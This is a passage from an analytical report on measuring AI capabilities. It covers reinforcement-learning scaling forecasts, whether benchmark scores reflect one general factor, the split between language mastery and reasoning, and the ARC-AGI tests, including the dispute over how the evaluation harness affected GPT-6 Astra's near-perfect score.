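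In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted much of Ord's argument but objected that his figure came from a few points on a few charts. In smaller experiments, a better training method had improved scores more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in computing. The objection is important because doubling the rate would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a 100-fold one. There was also little other evidence. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 chip-hours for what they called the first large systematic study of the question.

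Epoch AI also reported that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of that score fell about threefold in eight months.

Greenblatt argued in the Redwood Research essay that better training environments had already produced part of the progress in 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included their effect. He was answering people who expected a sudden leap once companies replaced poor environments with good ones. Assuming the trend continued, he expected that in three years models would complete half of month-long, easily checked tasks.

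Going from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes to a working month, about 167 hours, takes about six doublings. Greenblatt's trend implies one doubling every six months. METR's latest estimate is one every 3.6 months, so by that measure progress in 2026 was clearly faster than Greenblatt's trend, though part of the difference may come from METR's changes to its tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed closer to its earlier trend, with Claude Fable 5.2 somewhat ahead of it.

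Neither measure shows how much of this came from better environments. Anthropic's recent acceleration may be an example, but if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI, so its acceleration doesn't show that the industry as a whole leapt ahead.

Ord's forecast is harder to test because companies don't publish how much computing they use for reinforcement learning. Fable 5.2 is 24 index points above GPT-5, about the same as GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, and the newer gain took 15 months instead of 29. The returns to this training may still have fallen as Ord expected, but if so, other sources of progress made up for it.

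### Gains outside the trained fields

The most direct test of transfer would be to train one pre-trained model on checkable tasks in one field, then test it in distant fields while allowing the same amount of reasoning. For the strongest models, only their developers could run this test, because the pre-trained versions aren't public. Outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence, such as how well reasoning models do on unfamiliar tasks.

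Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a guessing game for this kind of comparison. The player has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red or green with equal chance. Some buttons are unavailable in each round. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the mostly red button. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time and perfect play 67.8%. People succeeded about 61% of the time, and the best models did about as well.

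Among 19 open models, the type of training explained 86% of the variation in success, the number of weights explained 9%, and the two together explained 89%. This suggests that training matters more than size, but the comparison mixes training with time to reason, because the researchers allowed the "base" group to answer with only one token while the reasoning models could work through the evidence first. Time to reason clearly mattered, since GPT-5, a closed model outside that group, chose much better when it reasoned at length.

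The improvement was also uneven. Guiomar and colleagues separated losses from pressing uninformative buttons from losses from misreading the results. Extended reasoning reduced the losses from misreading by 10.9 percentage points, but those from poor button choices by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, models lost less than people by misreading the results (an average of 2.9 points, compared with 5.8) but more by choosing buttons badly (5.1 points, compared with 1.5). One possible explanation is that mathematics problems supply all the necessary information, so practice on them teaches a model to use evidence without teaching it to look for more.

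Gains can also fail to spread within a field. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained models on step-by-step solutions to nested problems, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding 1. Ordinary models learned to solve new problems of the same kind, but failed when the solutions were only modestly longer than those in training. Models that handled each part without access to the rest stayed accurate on much longer problems.

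The ordinary models had access to all the earlier working, so they could learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to match the final answer throughout training. These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, but a program that checks only final answers would reward such a shortcut as long as it worked on the training tasks.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt said that transfer looks "pretty good" for mathematics so far and that he expects it to be "pretty good, but not amazing" for AI research. He thinks current models can match mediocre machine learning researchers and are strongest where feedback comes quickly. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, suspects that most progress still depends on data from human experts. If so, each new field would need its own expert data.

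AI research is useful for comparing these views because companies train models so heavily for it. Models now usually match or beat skilled people on METR's optimisation tasks, where a program can measure the result. But the newest models did no better than guessing when Sarah Wang asked them to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Her test is small and covers only one kind of judgment, but that judgment should have improved if practice on checkable research tasks spread easily to the rest of a researcher's work.

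## Whether scores on different tests reflect one general ability

If practice in one field improves a model in others, a model that does well on one kind of test should usually do well on the rest. Current models fit this pattern. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

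Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying ability caused this, and called it g, for general intelligence. Later researchers found the same pattern with many kinds of tests and in many countries, but they still disagree about its cause. Researchers now have the same disagreement about language models.

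### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, is 1, which gives ten benchmarks a total variance of 10. If the columns rise and fall together, one number per model can replace much of the table. Principal component analysis computes this number as a weighted sum of the model's rescaled scores. It chooses the weights that give the sum the largest possible variance across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance divided by the total is the share of the variation it accounts for.

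Suppose every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√n each, and

variance of the first component = 1 + (n − 1)r

share of the total = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 7.3/10, or 73%, of the variance in scores. If the ten tests were unrelated, it would explain 10%. With only two tests correlated at 0.7, it explains 85%, so a high share is weaker evidence of a general ability when it comes from only a few tests.

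Factor analysis is similar, but it divides each score into a shared part and a part specific to the test, which includes measurement error:

score on test i = λᵢ × g + specific part

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, and the loading λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on that factor. The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the example, every loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variation. That is slightly less than the component's share, because the factor leaves out variation specific to one test. If one factor can't reproduce the correlations, researchers add more.

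### One factor or several

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and the team interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, meaning the prediction of ordinary text. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method produced much the same three groups. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), a pattern that a single ability couldn't easily produce.

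Later studies with more models found a dominant general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 open models, removed near-copies and kept 591. Across 12 tests, the average correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In people, the correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50 and the factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%. Based on a theory of human intelligence, they had expected four abilities beyond the general factor, but they found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

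Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor was enough to describe the scores, and it accounted for 75% of the variation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that the first component accounted for about 80% of the variation across 77 models and seven benchmarks.

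The first component explains less of the variation in scores when the tests are more varied. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounts for only about half. The benchmarks include games, computer-aided design and office tasks done by agents, as well as exam questions. Many models had not been run on every test, so Epoch estimated the missing scores, which could have affected the result.

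The three factors that Burnell's team found don't rule out a general one. They correlated positively with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a broader factor could underlie them. The later studies also used different tasks, which didn't include predicting ordinary text.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. The best overall was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They tested each structure on answers left out of the analysis, checking how often it gave a right answer a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly paired wrong one. The general factor alone did this in 90% of pairs, so one overall score captures a lot, but adding the separate factors raised the figure to 95%. Separate factors without a general one did equally well, but they couldn't explain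 why the benchmarks were correlated.

### Why separate abilities could look like one

A general factor describes correlations between test scores, and different causes can produce the same correlations. Spearman would explain the correlation of 0.7 between the ten tests by saying that one ability accounts for 70% of the variation in each. But the models might instead have ten separate abilities that all improve when the developer spends more. If spending accounts for 70% of the variation in each test, any two tests will also have a correlation of 0.7.

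The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916: each test draws on many small skills. Suppose every test uses a random 70% of a large pool of independent skills. Any two tests then share 49% of the pool, which is 70% of what each one uses, so their correlation is again 0.7. The first component accounts for 73% of the variation in all three cases, so we can't tell from that figure which explanation is right.

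Kearns's University of Oxford thesis examines model size as a cause. Its subject is construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, scores on two mathematics tests should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If all the tests agree equally well, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

Kearns argues that the earlier analyses mistake model size for an ability. Their methods come from research on people, who have no equivalent of size, the number of weights a developer gives a model. In data on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks, ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Larger models tended to score higher on it. Kearns instead proposes a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and each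 ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve, with an allowance for measurement error.

The dominant factor then split into three, two large (41% and 36%) and one smaller (14%). The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, the second covers tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third covers keeping track of changes over several steps. The second improves at a larger model size than the first, and the third at a larger size still.

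Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size, but the thesis's results don't fully support this. The factor split in almost the same way (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, so the curve seems to have caused the split. Size also predicted less than half the variation in the original dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, that would reduce the first component's share from about 66% to about 51%.

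Something besides the number of weights therefore makes scores rise together. It could be a general ability or the amount and quality of training text, which Kearns did not control for. Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than Ruan's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Release date could also explain why scores on different tests correlate. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher when benchmarks cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the upward trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So a model that was good for its date on one test was usually good for its date on the others. Differences in spending could still explain this, since two companies may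 release models in the same month on very different budgets.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also divided the models by period and analysed four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
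| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that abilities are diversifying as reasoning models arrive. That may be true, but the last period has only four models, and Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Saturation probably contributed to the fall too, because models' scores on a saturated test differ mostly by noise, which lowers the test's correlations with other tests.

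After Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of trade-offs hidden by the general factor, but the average would be about −1/4 whether or not there were any trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be negative. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, still had a positive correlation, and so did GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests that models differ in whether they are stronger at difficult reasoning or at routine procedures.

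### Overlapping tests and shared training

The strength of a general factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study came from one exam, MMLU. Scores for law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with scores for health, although the subjects have little in common. The shared multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on multiple-choice questions accounted for most of the newer models' lead on several tests. Such practice would raise correlations between those tests even if general reasoning did not improve.

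Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three tests that psychologists use with people. In one of them, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the model has to complete a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing. The average score on the three adapted tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, but the picture version of the matrices alone correlated at only 0.09. The study compared at most ten models, so the true correlation for the picture version could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result is a reason to doubt that a factor found mainly in text tests extends to pictures, but it doesn't rule that out.

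Developers' choices could also explain the general factor. Epoch AI describes a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for it. In the deep explanation, one ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Average scores would look much the same in both cases.

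Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent explanation in the second component of its data. Models that scored high on this component were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. But the second component was only borderline significant, and the Claude models date from 2024 and 2025.

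### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it represents intelligence or achievement. They define intelligence as the capacity to solve new kinds of problem, and achievement as expertise gained through training on similar material. A student who has worked through past papers in every subject may get high marks in every exam and still be slow to grasp an unfamiliar problem. Scores from a group of students who had done different amounts of this practice would show a strong general factor.

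Their data couldn't separate the two. Of the three tests they chose to represent reasoning about new problems, two were school mathematics and the third involved identifying the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They describe these tests as acceptable at best.

In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that experts on human intelligence write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the first level, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, the computer would have to organise the information itself, using only the algorithms it already had. Detterman would count only success at the second level as intelligence.

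For language models, this means using new kinds of test that developers haven't prepared for. If the general factor reflects intelligence, a model's overall score should predict its results on these tests about as well as on familiar ones. If it reflects achievement, the predictions should get worse the less the tests resemble the training material. Epoch AI suggests a similar check but points out that outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for them. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could bias the choice of tests.

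Training a model in one field and testing it in distant ones would be more convincing than either. Epoch notes that if gains didn't transfer between fields, companies would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Models could still improve at nearly everything, but only while companies kept paying.

Even if a general factor did reflect intelligence, it wouldn't show how intelligent the models were. Halving every score would leave the correlations unchanged. A task that every model fails doesn't affect the factor either, because factor analysis uses only differences between models. A strong general factor is therefore not evidence that models are close to AGI in Legg and Hassabis's sense, which requires all the cognitive abilities of a human brain.

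### Differences that an overall score hides

If a general factor accounts for 75% of the variation in test scores, a model with exactly average overall ability would still typically score half a standard deviation above or below the average on any one test. That is small compared with the gap in overall ability between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, but it matters a lot when comparing two leading models.

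In Lee's comparison, Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Epoch AI says the 90% interval around a recent model's index score extends about three points in each direction, so the overall lead could be due to chance. Someone choosing between the two models would learn more from their results in the relevant subject than from the index.

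Successive models from one company can also improve unevenly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own benchmarks, compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose only modestly, but the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, fell from 92% to 51%. On long knowledge-work assignments, Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse, and Sol still led all models in that area.

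### Whether different developers' models are becoming alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the best-known case that different models are becoming more similar. A neural network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers. Two networks' lists can't be compared number by number, so Huh and colleagues compared which items had similar lists in each network. For each item, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in one network were also its nearest neighbours in the other.

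Huh and colleagues found that image models that were good at more tasks had internal representations more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of image models, although the two kinds had trained on different material. The researchers suggest that capable networks are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. But the similarity between language and image models reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether this was a strong match obscured by noise or a weak one.

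Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also from 2025, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

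Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead people as well as models. Similar training data is another likely cause, which is consistent with Marcus's point about companies following the same path. Checking one company's model against another's is less useful than it seems, because both may make the same mistake.

The similarity also weakens the evidence for a general factor. Factor analysis usually treats each model as an independent case, but Hardy and colleagues point out that many models on the leaderboard they studied are retrained, merged or compressed copies of a small number of originals. 4,000 such models therefore provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 people would.

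## Mastery of language, or reasoning about new problems

Most of the tests behind the general factor consist of written questions, so a model with an excellent command of written language has an advantage on nearly all of them. Readers also tend to take fluent writing as a sign of clear thinking, which is riskier with language models than with people. To find out whether new versions also reason better, researchers have tried to separate reasoning from command of language and to test it with as little language as possible.

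### Formal and functional competence

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people mean. Saying "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a formal error, while saying the keys are still in the cabinet just after watching a friend take them out is a functional one.

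The distinction draws on brain research. In most people, a group of areas mainly in the left hemisphere responds strongly to reading, listening and speaking, but hardly at all to arithmetic or logic puzzles, which activate other areas. Some people who have lost most of these language areas to strokes can barely produce or understand a sentence, but can still do arithmetic and play chess. Mahowald and colleagues thought that language models had come close to human formal competence, but that the models' functional competence was patchy and often depended on specialised training or added tools.

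The brain evidence shows that language and reasoning can be separate in people, but a neural network that learns everything from text may be organised differently. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that learning to predict text well enough requires learning what the text is about. His example is a detective novel that names the murderer on its last page. A model that has learned only grammar can predict that a name comes next, but to give the right name a high probability, a model would have to infer the murderer from the clues.

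The argument is sound, but the incentive can be tiny. With ten suspects, a model that guesses gives the right name a probability of 10% and receives a penalty of 2.3. A model that has worked out the answer with 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.1. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that difference on one token lowers the average penalty by about 0.00002. Other words in the novel also depend on the plot, but a model can become very good at prediction before it becomes good at working out who the murderer is.

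Learning to predict a sequence sometimes gives a network an internal model of what the sequence describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This shows that such learning is possible, but Othello has simple, fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it happens with ordinary text.

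### Two experiments on language

In an early study, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) doubted that models had mastered even the formal side of language. They asked three successive OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct, repeating each question ten times. Half of the sentences were correct. The last two columns of the table follow from the overall accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

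| Model | Overall accuracy | "Yes" answers | Accuracy on correct sentences | Accuracy on incorrect sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% |

The versions differed mainly in how readily they answered yes, much like the GPT-4 snapshots that called nearly every number prime or nearly every number composite. The models also gave different answers to the same sentence, and davinci-002 was so unstable on incorrect sentences that one answer did not predict the next.

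Asking models whether a sentence is grammatical may be the wrong test, however. Most people speak grammatically without being able to judge unusual sentences in textbook terms, and the models wrote nearly flawless English. Hu, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2024 that researchers should look at the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect sentences. They found that models did well by that measure on the same grammatical constructions and matched many of the finer variations in people's judgments. The debate concerns models older than GPT-4, and mastery of ordinary grammar is no longer seriously disputed.

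A more recent experiment tested whether learning a language helps a model learn something outside language. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on arithmetic without the number zero. The largest had 124 million weights, as many as the smallest GPT-2. The models were trained on 10,000 sums such as 4+9−8+8=13, in which the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. The researchers then tested them on sums such as 2+6+0=8 and 3−3=0.

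None of the models could handle zero without examples. Zero seems to have been especially difficult, because the models coped when the researchers left out a different digit instead. They improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of sums with zero. Some models had first trained on English text, from which the researchers had removed mathematical symbols to rule out prior practice, and these models needed about half as many examples.

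Exposure to English made a mathematical idea easier to learn, which counts against a strict separation between language and reasoning in neural networks. But the team had converted most numerals in the text into words, so the models may still have read about quantities, perhaps even about "zero". Training on other structured material, such as music, might also have helped. The models' failure without examples is weak evidence about current models, which are thousands of times larger and can reason at length.

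### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A high level of skill does not by itself establish intelligence, because a developer can produce it by building in the necessary knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. If two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, then under Chollet's definition the more intelligent one started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience.

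A test that compares people and machines on these terms has to limit how much prior knowledge can help. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, therefore uses coloured grids instead of words. The puzzles draw on basic ideas that children acquire early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Language models usually receive the grids as text, in rows of numbers, but a large vocabulary and many memorised facts help little in solving them.

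ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, bases its definition of AGI on the same idea. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

### The first two ARC-AGI tests

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has the same format as ConceptARC, in which the player works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new one. Models long did worse than people on these puzzles, but people don't find them trivial. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, while 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Whether a model has reached "human level" therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

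GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and four years later GPT-4o scored only about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. Larger models and more training text had barely raised scores, but reasoning at length raised them sharply. This fits the view that command of language and reasoning about new problems can improve separately.

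ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used more complicated rules. ARC Prize included only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, no system scored above 5% early that year, but GPT-5.1 scored 17.6% and its successor GPT-5.2, released in December, scored 52.9%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by the end of December the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks with its own software built around GPT-5.2.

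Very small models that know no language have also done surprisingly well. Two of them won 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which had no pre-training and learned from one puzzle at a time, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1. These results confirm that the puzzles don't require language. They also show that a model can score well on them without being able to do anything else, so a high score can be evidence of general reasoning only if the model was not built for the test.

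ARC Prize also runs a contest in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. ARC Prize reported that the 2025 winner scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at 20 cents per task. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that four teams had passed its 85% target. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden tasks. The contestants had worked towards this test for years, so Chen's result is better evidence of what focused engineering can do than of the general ability of language models.

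### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games, each with several levels and no instructions. The blogger ddxgz puts the number of games at 135 in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize published 25 and keeps the rest hidden. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, along with the available actions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

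The score depends on how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on the games and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who completed it. A player scores 100% by completing every level in no more actions than the median. Extra actions and unfinished levels lower the score.

People therefore don't score 100% on average, although every game is solvable by people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. Charts that show a human line at 100% make this easy to miss.

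When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%. OpenAI found Sol's low score puzzling because the model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI then began to examine the software that ARC Prize used for the test.

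### The dispute about the harness

ARC Prize's standard harness connects every company's model to the games in the same minimal way. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again at each step. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

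OpenAI changed two settings to match those it already used in ChatGPT and Codex. One kept the model's reasoning from step to step. The other, compaction, replaced old parts of the record with a summary instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. The headline comparison was still poor, because Sol's 38.3% came from public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from hidden ones. With the standard harness, Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones.

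ARC Prize used both methods to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on its "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish but uses to test companies' models over the internet. It calls the second method the Provider Adapter. The table gives the results for each setting of how long the model could reason, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
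|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, distrusts the headline figure because of the gap. She points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. She also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure comes from the standard harness.

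Constantin is right about that comparison, but a fair one still shows a large improvement. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With reasoning retained, it rose from 38.3% for Sol on the public games to 99.9% for Astra on the semi-private ones. If the harness had supplied the solutions, Sol should have done nearly as well as Astra with similar settings.

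In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to "none", so the model presumably had little or no private reasoning to carry forward, yet the adapter still raised the score by 61 points. Much of that gain must come from something else, most likely a better record of what had happened in the game. This makes the standard harness look more like a handicap than a neutral test of reasoning. A person under the same conditions would forget every thought after each move and have to continue from a partial list of moves and a few notes.

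There is still a case for the standard harness. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. Long projects do require this skill, because no system can hold all the relevant information at once. A common harness also lets outsiders compare companies fairly, whereas the adapter carries forward reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which seems best. The adapter score better indicates the performance a customer would get, and the standard score shows how well a model performs with only the notes it chose to keep.

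The gap is somewhat narrower for GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that in November it became the first model to score 100% with the adapter, and that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. The gap is wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, at 81.2%. The standard harness does not help models remember, so the rise in the top standard score suggests that the best models are also getting better at keeping useful notes.

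Other teams had already reached very high scores with more elaborate software. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With it, Claude models scored 99% on the public games and Sol scored 95%. The team reran low-scoring games and kept the better result, which raises the average. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

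Schema probably fails Chollet's rule because its designers built their method of discovering rules into the software, although no one had told it the rules of any particular game. Models from July could evidently do most of the steps, such as proposing a rule and testing it, but without help they didn't organise those steps into a good strategy. Astra did much more of this organising unaided.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published announcement. OpenAI said that it always checks results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one run with a better one. With the adapter, all six scores are between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the choice of run matters little, and far less than the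 choice of harness.

### What a near-perfect score shows

Astra learned these games quickly. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after models could finish the games. A system that found solutions by trying everything would have needed many more actions.

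Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out the rules. It invented a compact shorthand for objects, controls and plans. In one note it recorded which squares rotated a mechanism or made it longer, and in another it listed the order in which to extend and retract the mechanism's parts. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, Astra wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

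A count of actions doesn't measure the cost of the thinking between them. The semi-private set must have fewer than 110 games, so Astra's cheapest run cost more than $150 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. The comparison is crude because pay doesn't measure mental effort, but a person who could consult an expensive computer before every move would also need fewer moves.

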